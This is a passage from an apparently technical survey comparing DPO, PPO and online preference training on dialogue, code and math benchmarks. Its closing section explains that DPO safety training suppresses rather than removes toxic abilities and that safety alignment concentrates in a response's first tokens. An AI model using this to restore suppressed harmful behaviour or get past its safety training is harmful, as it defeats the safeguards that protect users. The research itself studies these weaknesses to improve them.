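The dialogue experiment had no working PPO baseline. A public PPO model never did better than the base Pythia 2.8B, whatever prompt or temperature Rafailov and colleagues tried. As a stand-in, they sampled 128 responses and kept the one with the highest reward-model score, and DPO did about as well or better. They had barely tuned DPO, so these results support the claim that it was much easier to use than the PPO implementations of the time, but they don't show how DPO compares with PPO at its best.

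### Stronger PPO baselines

Xu and colleagues first tried to improve PPO by normalizing its advantages (the gaps between actual and predicted reward), using much larger batches, and slowly updating the reference model as a moving average of the policy. The table shows the effect of adding these changes one at a time. The dialogue column gives the score that a separate reward model assigned to Llama 2 7B's responses. The other columns give the percentage of programming problems that Code Llama 34B solved within five attempts on the easiest part of the APPS benchmark, and within 1,000 attempts on CodeContests, a harder benchmark.

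| Training | HH-RLHF dialogue | APPS, introductory | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.532 | 38.6 | 12.0 |
| PPO with batches of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0 | 7.7 |
| With normalized advantages | 0.716 | 38.1 | 15.4 |
| With larger batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3 | 19.6 |
| With a moving reference as well | 0.718 | 44.4 | 21.4 |

On code, the basic version of PPO seriously hurt performance, and that result alone would have suggested that reinforcement learning doesn't work. On dialogue, the changes to PPO made little difference, and even the basic version scored far above DPO's 0.611. When GPT-4 compared the best PPO model with DPO on dialogue, PPO won 42% of comparisons, DPO won 30%, and the rest were ties. Excluding ties, PPO won 58%, the same rate at which people had preferred DPO in the original summarization test.

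DPO was also more sensitive to a mismatch between the starting model and the data. On SafeRLHF, a dataset with helpfulness and safety labels, Xu and colleagues started from a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned only on general instructions. PPO raised the share of safe responses from 41.6% to 99.5%, while DPO raised it to 55.4%. Extra SFT on the dataset's safe responses brought DPO to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe brought it to 80.8%. Also removing pairs in which both were safe brought it to 95.8% but lowered the helpfulness score from 2.46 to −2.86.

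The widest gap appeared on CodeContests. In a test that allowed ten submissions chosen from 1,000 programs, the SFT model solved 15.2% of problems, PPO 22.4% and DPO none. But the two algorithms learned from different information. PPO received reliable feedback on every program the policy wrote, with a reward of 10 if it passed all the test cases and 0 otherwise, whereas DPO trained only on the correct and incorrect solutions in the dataset.

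A score of zero also means that DPO broke the model, which wrote meaningless code after one pass over the data. Likelihood displacement is a plausible cause, but the researchers don't report testing for it. The result shows a risk of running offline DPO on other people's code, but it doesn't measure how much better PPO's loss is. PPO didn't always help either. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, it scored 29.4% on the introductory APPS problems, slightly below SFT's 30.0%.

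### The same labels for both algorithms

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* compares the two algorithms on identical preference data. Both started from Tülu 2 13B, which averaged 56.8 across a suite of 11 benchmarks. DPO trained the model directly on the pairs, and PPO used a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same pairs.

| Dataset | DPO | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
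| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

PPO led on all five datasets, by an average of 0.7 points. The researchers report that this lead is statistically significant, but the five differences give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 1.3 points. In a later test of training speed, which they describe as using the same UltraFeedback setup, PPO scored 61.7 instead of 62.2. This apparent variation between runs is nearly as large as PPO's average lead.

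The difference between PPO and DPO also varied widely by skill. PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding, 2.3 higher on safety and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. The safety gain came entirely from Chatbot Arena, whose voters seem to tolerate toxic answers. On that dataset, PPO scored 79.4 on safety and DPO scored 67.3, while on the other four PPO was slightly less safe on average. PPO models were also much more likely to write out their reasoning on math problems, which may explain some of the reasoning gain.

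The choice of data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. Comparing this range with PPO's average lead over DPO somewhat overstates the contrast, since a range across 14 options will usually exceed a difference between two. But even without the two Chatbot Arena datasets, which made the model much less safe, the range is 4.8 points, seven times PPO's lead.

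A better reward model improved PPO only slightly. When used to pick the best of 16 responses, a 70-billion-parameter reward model improved on the SFT model by 10.3 points and a 13-billion-parameter one by 5.8. After PPO training, the larger model's advantage shrank to 0.6 points overall, mostly from GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%.

PPO can also learn from prompts that have no labeled responses, which offline DPO can't use. With the large reward model and prompts from GSM8K's training set, PPO raised accuracy on the test set from 46% to 62%. A broader mix of extra math and coding prompts brought no overall gain. On Llama 3 8B, DPO averaged 64.1, PPO 64.9 with a reward model of the same size, and PPO 65.8 with the larger one. (The text of *Unpacking DPO and PPO* describes DPO as the better method there, which contradicts its own numbers.)

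### What "online" combines

PPO differs from offline DPO in several ways, so these comparisons can't show which difference matters. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) classifies methods by whether they sample from the current policy and whether they use a "negative gradient", which deliberately lowers the probability of some responses. The table adds whether each method uses a separate model to judge new responses. ReST repeatedly samples responses, keeps the best and fine-tunes on them.

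| Method | New samples from the policy | Separate judge | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on preferred responses | No | No | No |
| DPO, IPO | No | No | Yes |
| ReST | Between rounds | Yes | No |
| Iterated DPO | Between rounds | Yes | Yes |
| Online IPO | Throughout | Yes | Yes |
| PPO | Throughout | Yes | Yes |

PPO's negative gradient comes from its advantages. If three responses to a prompt have rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and the expected reward is 0.5, training makes the first less likely, although its reward is positive. SFT on selected responses can make the others less likely only indirectly, by making the selected ones more likely.

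Tajwar and colleagues studied simple bandit problems, synthetic language tasks, and language models trained on AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback. Methods with either on-policy sampling or a negative gradient generally beat offline methods with neither, and the benefits of the two were complementary. Their theoretical explanation is that maximum likelihood tends to spread probability across all the good responses, whereas methods with on-policy sampling or a negative gradient quickly concentrate it on some of them.

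On-policy sampling helps most when the reference model rarely generates the best responses. A negative gradient helps most when the preference data also differ greatly from what the reference model generates. If the reference model already generates the best responses often, offline supervised training can be enough.

Online training has an advantage when the best responses are rare. Suppose the best kind of answer has a probability of 0.001 under the reference model, and each round of training doubles its odds. A dataset with two samples per prompt contains such an answer in only about 0.2% of its pairs. An online learner samples one about 3% of the time after five rounds and half the time after ten, so the judge can keep correcting the policy as these answers become common.

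This gradual search is a limited form of exploration. The policy can only sample responses it has some chance of writing, and a learned reward model can only reward what it already rates highly. Running a new program against tests, by contrast, reveals something that was not in the training data.

### Fresh samples without PPO

Iterated DPO keeps DPO's loss but trains on fresh samples. In each round, the policy generates new responses, a reward model or a program labels them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. The new policy then becomes the reference model for the next round. On SafeRLHF, Xu and colleagues reached 86.7% safe responses after one round and 99.9% after four, matching PPO, but the helpfulness score stayed near −3 while PPO's was positive. On HH-RLHF, iterated DPO scored 0.678 with the separate reward model, closing more than half the gap between DPO and PPO.

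Training on fresh samples did not make DPO competitive with PPO on code. On introductory APPS problems, iterated DPO with Code Llama 34B scored 34.2%, below both SFT (38.6%) and PPO (44.4%), even though its preference labels came from test cases and were almost perfectly accurate. The policy wrote five programs per problem, and when none was correct, a solution from the dataset served as the preferred response. The preferred response was therefore often off-policy on the hardest problems, where the policy most needed to learn.

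Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, removed PPO from the comparison by using IPO's loss both offline and online. An 11-billion-parameter preference model replaced human judges and relabeled the response pairs in four public datasets: Reddit summaries, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and Chatbot Arena. The offline policy, which had 770 million parameters, trained on those pairs. For the online runs, a second preference model, the same size as the policy, trained on the same pairs and then judged the policy's new responses.

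The online policies generally won more comparisons than the offline ones at the same KL divergence, and their best win rates were higher on all four datasets. The advantage was largest on summaries and helpful dialogue. Quality eventually fell for both kinds of policy as they over-optimized. Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths offline but used one configuration online, so extra tuning of the online method on these datasets can't explain its lead.

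### Tests of the possible explanations

Coverage is the usual theoretical explanation for an online advantage. To test it, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them, and trained an offline policy on the result. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly. Shuffling kept the same responses and labels but removed most of the advantage, except on Chatbot Arena. A little shuffling did no harm. The advantage depended on training the policy on each response at about the time it might have generated it.

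This doesn't rule out coverage as an explanation in general. When the researchers replaced IPO with plain SFT on the better of two responses, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training. With larger policies, up to 11 billion parameters, shuffled data also came closer to online results on two of the three tasks. The ordinary offline runs also improved with size, but more slowly, so scale alone did not close the gap.

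Better responses in the dataset didn't help much either. The researchers sampled both responses in each pair from a finished online policy, which wrote far better answers than the SFT model, and had the 11-billion-parameter judge label them. Offline training on this data only slightly improved the SFT model. Data with at least one response from the SFT model worked better, and the original pairs, which closely resembled the SFT model's output, were hard to improve on. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* also found that response quality made little difference. With 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs from strong, middling or weak models, DPO averaged 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, respectively.

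Online training kept its advantage even when the loss was SFT on the better response, which has no negative gradient, although on Chatbot Arena the offline version did as well or better. Fresh samples therefore have some value apart from how a loss treats dispreferred responses.

The last explanation is that offline policies classify preference pairs less accurately than a preference model does. A preference model classified 70–90% of its training pairs correctly, while an offline policy's implicit reward peaked at about 70%. But among offline policies, higher accuracy was not associated with a higher win rate. Online policies wrote better responses, yet they often ranked fewer than half of the recorded pairs correctly. Online training keeps changing the pairs, so the policy is never trained to classify a fixed set.

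### How online training can help without new labels

In most of these experiments, the online method's reward model learns from the same preference pairs as the offline method, and the policy's new samples add no information about what people want. Tajwar and colleagues therefore describe this kind of RLHF as offline reinforcement learning that uses a learned model to score the policy's samples. DPO and RLHF have the same solution under ideal conditions, so the difference in their results must come from how finite models learn.

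A separate preference model may learn more from the same pairs than a policy does. Tang and colleagues' preference model was generally more accurate than either trained policy on responses that the online policy generated during training. They suggest that a single score is easier to learn than a difference between the probabilities of two whole responses. However, their preference model also took both responses as input together, while an implicit reward scores each one separately, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the reward is represented.

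The weak link between a finished policy's accuracy as a judge and its win rate is not strong evidence against this explanation, because online training depends on the accuracy of the judge that labels new samples. A better test would compare judges of different accuracy while keeping the policy and sampling fixed. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports a comparison close to this, in which much better reward models produced only small gains outside arithmetic.

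The other possibility is that offline training adjusts probabilities that hardly affect the output. At a beta of 0.1, lowering a dispreferred response's probability from $10^{-20}$ to $10^{-25}$ widens DPO's margin by about 1.15, even though the policy would almost never have produced that response anyway. Online training uses responses that the policy generates, so it stops lowering a bad response's probability once the policy no longer produces it.

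The experiments of Tang and colleagues support this second explanation, or at least show that accurate labels are not enough. Their offline policies learned from labels by the same 11-billion-parameter judge that decided the final win rates, while their online policies learned from an imperfect copy of that judge. Training on fresh responses with imperfect labels still worked better than training on old responses with perfect ones. Both explanations can also be true, because fresh samples are useful only if the judge generalizes to them.

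### Costs and the size of the gap

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports that training a 13-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback took about nine hours with DPO. PPO took three days on 256 of Google's TPU chips, plus about ten hours to train the reward model beforehand. PPO therefore took roughly nine times as long in total, though the runs may not all have used the same number of chips. Generating responses took more than 95% of PPO's training time.

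Larger generation batches cut one PPO run from 60 hours to 12, but the policy then trained on some responses that were several updates old. The average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, almost the same as DPO's 61.0. With four responses per prompt, the run took 32 hours and scored 61.4. These differences are small enough to be noise, but they suggest that PPO can lose its advantage on general benchmarks when a developer saves time by using fewer fresh samples.

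PPO also takes more engineering. Making more than one pass over the prompts brought no improvement and sometimes made training collapse. Updating several times on the same batch also destabilized training. With the larger generation batches, training was unstable until the developers recomputed probabilities and value estimates just before each update. The best stopping point also depended on the benchmark. In longer runs with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, scores on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 rose through three passes, but accuracy on GSM8K peaked after one pass, and performance on a test of following precise instructions peaked after half a pass.

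Iterated DPO is a less resource-intensive compromise. It needs a judge and new responses, but no value function, and it can generate all the responses for a round before training begins. The shuffling test suggests that slightly old samples are good enough, although it doesn't show how long a round can be.

The gap between online and offline methods tends to be small when the preference pairs resemble the starting model's own outputs, good answers are already fairly common, and the evaluation covers general chat. On HH-RLHF pairs, PPO led by only 0.1 points in the 13-billion-parameter comparison. The gap is larger when correct answers are rare and a program can check each attempt, as on competitive programming problems. It was also large on arithmetic in Li's March 2026 study of a newer model, where online reinforcement learning averaged 58.0% on GSM8K at 1.5 billion parameters, compared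 with 49.1% for DPO.

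## Multi-step reasoning and the training recipes of released models

Offline DPO lags furthest behind online reinforcement learning on arithmetic and programming, where solutions take many steps and one mistake can make the result wrong. A preference label marks a whole solution as better or worse, so a single label may cover hundreds of tokens, and most of them are correct even when the solution fails.

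### One label for six steps

*Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model had to find the smallest positive $x$ such that $x + 4609$ and 2104 leave the same remainder when divided by 12. The model answered 6, but the correct answer is 3.

| Step | What the model wrote | Correct? | DPO on whole solutions | DPO on the wrong step only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x + 4609 \equiv 2104 \pmod{12}$ | Yes | Lowers its probability | No direct effect |
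| 2 | $x \equiv 2104 - 4609$ | Yes | Lowers its probability | No direct effect |
| 3 | $2104 - 4609 = -2505$ | Yes | Lowers its probability | No direct effect |
| 4 | $-2505 + 12 \times 210 = 30$ | No, it equals 15 | Lowers its probability | Lowers its probability |
| 5 | $x \equiv 30$ | Follows from step 4 | Lowers its probability | No direct effect |
| 6 | $x = 6$ | Follows from step 5 | Lowers its probability | No direct effect |

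DPO gives every token of the dispreferred solution the same weight. If that solution contains three correct steps, an error and two valid deductions, DPO pushes down the probability of the correct steps and valid deductions along with that of the error. If the preferred solution began with exactly the same three steps, the updates on those steps would cancel. But two solutions sampled separately rarely match word for word, so in practice the cancellation is only partial.

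With enough data, the noise should average out. Suppose a correct step appears in 90% of right solutions and 80% of wrong ones. Over ten pairs, DPO raises its probability nine times and lowers it eight times, for a small net increase. If a wrong step appears only in failed solutions, DPO lowers its probability every time. But a particular mistake may occur only once in a dataset, so averaging may not help.

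### Checked answers and a likelihood term

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, kept whole-solution pairs but changed the loss and refreshed the data between rounds of training, as in iterated DPO. Llama 2 70B Chat generated 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 GSM8K training problems. The preferred response in a pair could be a solution with the right final answer or the dataset's own human-written solution, and the dispreferred response was a solution with a wrong answer. Each round used 55,000 to 60,000 pairs.

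With $m$ as DPO's margin, the loss on a pair is

$$-\log\sigma(m) - \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x),$$

where $\alpha$ was 1 and beta was 0.1. For a 100-token solution, DPO at first pushes each log-probability with a weight of 0.05, and the likelihood term adds only 0.01 on the preferred side. By the time the margin reaches 2, DPO's weight has fallen to 0.012, so the added term is nearly as strong. It matters most late in training, when DPO's own support for the preferred solution has faded.

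The table shows accuracy in percent. The last row is the fourth round for GSM8K and the third for the other two tests. ARC-Challenge consists of multiple-choice science questions.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the preferred solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| That SFT, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
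| DPO with likelihood term, first round | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| DPO with likelihood term, last round | 81.6 | 86.7 | 20.8 |

These scores are outdated, and the model was already modest in 2024, but the comparisons are still informative. Adding the likelihood term raised the score by 11 points when training on the same GSM8K pairs. Running SFT first did not replace the term, which suggests that it has to be applied during DPO. With the term, the log-probability of preferred GSM8K solutions rose during training. Without it, that log-probability fell, which is likelihood displacement in a setting where few alternative answers are right.

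A second round of training on fresh solutions also helped, raising GSM8K accuracy from 73.1% to 78.0%. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round raised it only to 74.8%. The third round added 3.1 points and the fourth added 0.5.

Checking only the final answer accepts some solutions with bad reasoning. A random guess on a four-choice question is right a quarter of the time, so some preferred ARC solutions must have reached the right answer by luck, though accuracy still improved.

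### Pairs that diverge at the first wrong step

Lai and colleagues changed the pairs instead. Their Step-DPO conditions on the problem $x$ and the correct steps before the error, $s_{<k}$, and compares only the next step:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_w \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_w \mid x, s_{<k})} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_l \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_l \mid x, s_{<k})}\right).$$

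This is the ordinary DPO loss for two partial solutions that share their first steps, because the probabilities of those steps cancel. Step-DPO therefore differs from standard DPO only in its dataset.

To build the dataset, Lai and colleagues had the starting model solve problems step by step and kept the solutions with wrong answers. GPT-4 or a person then found the first error in each. The starting model wrote several new continuations from the last correct step, and the first step of a continuation that reached the right answer became the preferred step. In the remainder problem, that step divides −2505 by 12 and correctly obtains a remainder of 3. The process yielded about 10,000 pairs. Lai and colleagues set beta to 0.5 for the 72-billion-parameter models and 0.4 for the others.

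On MATH, Step-DPO raised an SFT version of Qwen2 72B from 61.7% to 64.7%, and one of Qwen2 7B from 54.8% to 55.8%. A smaller ablation with 5,000 pairs compared it with DPO:

| Model | SFT | DPO | Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 54.8 | 55.0 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2 72B | 61.7 | 62.5 | 64.1 |

With 5,000 test problems, each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The result for the larger model is fairly good evidence for Step-DPO, but the result for the smaller one is weak evidence. The test of who should write the preferred step is also weak evidence, since the model's own corrections gave 55.8% and GPT-4's gave 55.1%. On 30 competition problems from the AIME, Step-DPO raised one 72-billion-parameter model's correct answers from one to three and lowered another's from five to four.

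Step-DPO's pairs also carry a risk. They resemble each other closely, and DPO-Positive was a response to displacement on just such pairs.

Later methods label more of the solution or find errors without GPT-4. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) trains on every step, using scores from a process reward model, a network that rates individual reasoning steps. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes variants that use tree search to choose steps, a step-level version of KTO, and an extension to agents that replaces an action that caused a failure with a corrected one.

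### Three sizes of pair

*MDPO* (Lin, 2025) combines three kinds of preference pairs: whole solutions, continuations from a point where the reasoning goes wrong, and corrections of calculation errors. It uses the SimPO loss, conditioned on any steps that the two responses share.

To find where reasoning goes wrong, Lin sampled several continuations after each step and measured how many failed. If 40% of the continuations from step 3 fail and 80% of those from step 4 do, step 4 is probably bad. But Lin's rule flags any rise in the failure rate, and with few samples the measured rate will often rise by chance after a harmless step.

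Qwen2 7B Instruct scored as follows, in percent:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | 54.2 |
| DPO | 81.9 | 54.6 |
| SimPO | 82.1 | 54.9 |
| Step-DPO | 82.1 | 55.1 |
| All three kinds of pair | 83.4 | 56.5 |

The gains are small, and Lin does not report how much results vary between runs. In the GSM8K ablation, whole-solution pairs alone reached 82.5%, adding the second kind gave 83.2%, and adding the third gave 83.4%. Lin credits the second kind with the largest contribution, but by these figures whole-solution pairs added slightly more.

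The calculation pairs helped most clearly on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers. Training on them alone raised accuracy from 42.1% to 45.5%, compared with 42.9% for Step-DPO. But Lin had made some of the training problems by putting larger numbers into existing ones, which is also how GSM-Hard was made. Practice on that type of problem may be as good an explanation for the gain as the finer labels.

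### Why step-level pairs assign credit

*RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) uses the advantage function from reinforcement learning to explain the value of step-level pairs. Let $Q$ be the probability that a given policy, continuing from a partial solution, reaches the right answer. A step's advantage is the change in $Q$ that the step causes.

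Suppose a model that has written the three correct steps of the remainder problem succeeds 60% of the time. Its success rate falls to 5% after the faulty fourth step and rises to 90% after a correct one, so the faulty step has an advantage of −0.55 and the correct step +0.30. The later steps of the failed solution can lower the chance of success by at most another 0.05, so step 4 accounts for nearly all of the drop.

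Setlur and colleagues prove that DPO can use advantages without computing them, given the right pairs. Both steps in a pair must follow the same opening, sampled from the SFT model. The SFT model also supplies the dispreferred step, and a candidate's chance of becoming the preferred step must follow the logistic function of its lead in advantage. The best policy for DPO is then also the best policy for

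$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{sft}}}\left[\sum_i \log\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\; e^{A(x,\,y_{<i};\;y_i)/\beta}\right],$$

where $y_i$ is the $i$th step and $A$ its advantage. This objective imitates the SFT model's own steps but gives more weight to those that improve the odds of success. At a beta of 0.5, the correct fourth step has a weight of 1.82 and the faulty one 0.33. The result follows from DPO's usual derivation, with the advantage of a step in place of the reward of a response. *GPO* (2025), whose name has nothing to do with generalized preference optimization, proves a similar theorem.

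The method used in most of the experiments only approximates these conditions. Setlur and colleagues sampled eight wrong solutions per problem, estimated $Q$ after each step, and cut each solution off at the first step where $Q$ was lowest. They paired each shortened solution with a complete correct solution, which did not have to start with the same steps. Training therefore still lowers the probability of some correct early steps, as ordinary DPO does.

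Setlur and colleagues trained DeepSeekMath 7B and Llama 2 7B on problems written by GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Per-step DPO matched the accuracy that SFT would reach with eight times as many problems. DPO with arbitrary pairs of right and wrong solutions did no better than SFT, even after tuning beta. Following an idea from Pal and colleagues, they also paired the solutions that differed most in wording, which helped somewhat but less than per-step pairs.

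An eightfold saving in data corresponds to a smaller gain in accuracy. In these experiments, SFT's error rate fell roughly in proportion to $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where $D$ is the number of problems. Training on eight times as many problems therefore removes about 27% of the errors on GSM8K and 10% on MATH.

Wrong solutions also contain information that correct ones lack. Setlur and colleagues inserted misleading steps into solutions that still ended correctly. Training on these solutions produced a worse model than the SFT model that had generated them. Sampling continuations from each step can detect such steps, but checking the final answer can't.

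### After reinforcement learning on checkable answers

During 2025, online reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, became the common way to train reasoning. Its best-known algorithm, GRPO, also does not assign credit to individual steps. As *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes, every token in a solution gets the same advantage when the reward covers the whole solution. GRPO's success therefore weakens the claim that DPO falls short because its labels cover whole solutions. With a steady supply of new solutions, the averaging described earlier may provide much of the benefit of step labels.

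Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested the effect of fresh solutions directly. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on competition-style problems with whole-solution pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and varied how often the model that writes the solutions received the latest weights. Accuracy is in percent:

| Method | Updates between refreshes | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
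|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Refreshing the solutions while keeping the same loss raised the Math500 score by five points, and replacing DPO with GRPO brought no further gain. Li's March 2026 study found online reinforcement learning nine points ahead of offline DPO on GSM8K, and the Math500 experiment suggests that most of such a gap comes from the age of the data. The experiment covers only one model, so the relative effects of data age and algorithm could differ at larger scale.

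The experiment also helps show how stale the samples can be. Waiting a hundred updates between refreshes did no harm in mathematics. On open-ended chat prompts, where a reward model chose the pairs, that interval made training unstable, but intervals of five and ten worked. On these prompts too, online methods beat offline DPO by a wide margin. Online DPO scored higher than GRPO on AlpacaEval 2 but lower on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge (50.4 to 54.3).

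The likelihood term that Pang and colleagues found crucial did not help here. Lanchantin and colleagues attribute this to preferred solutions not losing much probability in their runs. Pang and colleagues trained for up to 5,000 steps on one fixed set of pairs, which may have given displacement more time to build up. In online DPO, the policy's next-token predictions became much less varied, and if the reference model stayed fixed, solutions could suddenly become shorter and accuracy could fall.

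Reasoning research still uses preference losses. *LegalDrill* (2026), which studies legal reasoning in small models, presents repeated rounds of DPO as a current approach, with a stronger teacher as one possible source of pairs. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses Step-DPO with labels from a process reward model. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) instead uses online reinforcement learning, with a loss that contrasts right and wrong solutions by a margin that changes over training.

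### Where released models use DPO

Several developers of open models use both DPO and online reinforcement learning. According to Lambert, Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3, both from 2024, each had a stage of DPO or a variant, and Tülu 3's developers also used online reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo 2's developers took their best 7- and 13-billion-parameter DPO checkpoints and trained them further with RLVR on GSM8K, MATH and prompts with checkable constraints. The 13-billion-parameter model then scored lower on GSM8K and MATH than an earlier development version, so the developers added a run on GSM8K alone and another on MATH alone, and released the resulting model.

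*Olmo 3* (2025) describes the same training order for its Think and Instruct models, with SFT first, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning. The preference stage for Think uses delta learning, which trains on pairs of strong and weak answers. Separately, the developers ran reinforcement learning directly on the base model.

Mellum 2 has no preference stage between SFT and reinforcement learning. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions, Instruct and Thinking, each trained with a variant of GRPO from its own SFT checkpoint. The developers chose RLVR because a program could check the answer to every prompt in their data, so they did not need a noisy reward model. That reason wouldn't apply to a general chatbot, because many of the requests it handles have no single right answer.

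A published recipe is evidence that its developers found each stage worth including, but it is much weaker evidence that a stage beat the alternatives. Suppose a model scores 60 after SFT, 66 after DPO and 70 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning straight from the SFT model might also have reached 70, in which case DPO added nothing to the final score. Checking this would require a run without the DPO stage. Comparing Olmo 3 with Mellum 2 cannot replace that run, because their data and base models differ. Closed laboratories publish too little about their preference training to provide evidence for or against DPO.

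The order of the stages has better support. Lanchantin and colleagues used online DPO to train the same model on mathematics, on chat, and on both in either order. The chat scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4o as the judge, in percent:

| Training | Math500 | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 36.2 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 62.8 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 71.9 |
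| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 78.8 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 65.6 |

Chat training lowered the model's mathematics score by 12 points, and when it came after mathematics training, it erased the gains from that training. Training on mathematics last recovered most of those gains and kept the chat score high. This fits the practice of placing RLVR after preference tuning, though the released models used offline pairs in the first stage and had far more varied data. Training on both together did about as well in mathematics as training on mathematics alone, so separate stages may not be necessary when the preference data can also be generated online.

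## Safety training with preference pairs: depth and robustness

Developers also use preference pairs for safety training, with a refusal or harmless answer as the preferred response and a harmful one as the dispreferred response. The loss falls as the model becomes less likely to write the harmful response, whether it has lost the ability to write such text or still has the ability and uses it less. If the ability remains, an unusual prompt or further training may bring the behavior back.

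### What DPO changed inside GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined this in GPT-2 Medium. They first trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to recognize toxic comments from the model's hidden vectors, and it was right 94% of the time. The probe gives a direction in the space of hidden vectors that corresponds to toxicity.

They then looked for neurons that push in this direction. Each neuron in a feed-forward layer has a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$, and the layer adds

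$$\sum_i g(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

to the hidden vector $x$, where $g$ is the activation function. The key determines how active the neuron is, and the value is what it adds. From about 98,000 value vectors, Lee and colleagues picked the 128 most similar to the probe. Several of these mainly promoted insults and curse words. Subtracting just one of them from the last layer's hidden vector lowered the average toxicity score of the model's text from 0.453 to 0.305.

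DPO training on pairs of toxic and nontoxic continuations lowered the score to 0.208, but the weights hardly changed. Every parameter vector, including those of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. Small changes across many layers together shifted the hidden vectors, which then matched the toxic neurons' keys less closely and activated those neurons less. When Lee and colleagues scaled up the keys of only seven toxic neurons, the score rose back to 0.458, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before.

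This is strong evidence that the model could still write toxic text, but weaker evidence about how DPO had suppressed it, because amplifying toxic neurons might make any model more toxic.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested the explanation more directly. In each pre-DPO model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by reducing these neurons' activations, this change should have reproduced most of the drop in toxicity. It reproduced 24% of the drop in GPT-2 Medium, 17% in Mistral 7B, 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2% in Gemma 2 2B.

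The rest came from small shifts across the other feed-forward neurons. Slightly more than half of all neurons changed in ways that reduced toxicity, and the others changed in ways that increased it. Copying only the helpful changes reproduced 85% of DPO's effect in Llama, 94% in Gemma, and more than the full effect in the other two models. Exceeding the full effect is expected, since the test left out the changes that increased toxicity. Yang and colleagues sort the helpful neurons into four groups, by whether they push toward or away from toxicity and whether they were active before training. These groups together contain every neuron whose change reduced toxicity, so the grouping describes the effect more than it explains it.

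Both papers suggest that DPO kept the weight changes small by limiting drift from the reference model. A short training run at a low learning rate could also have kept them small. Neither paper's main experiments include SFT or PPO, so they don't show whether the pattern is specific to DPO.

### Change concentrated in the first tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) examined where in a response safety training has its effect. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers from another model. At each token of each answer, they measured the KL divergence between the next-token predictions of a chat model and those of its base model. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later, and the chat model predicted the rest of a harmful answer much as the base model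 did.

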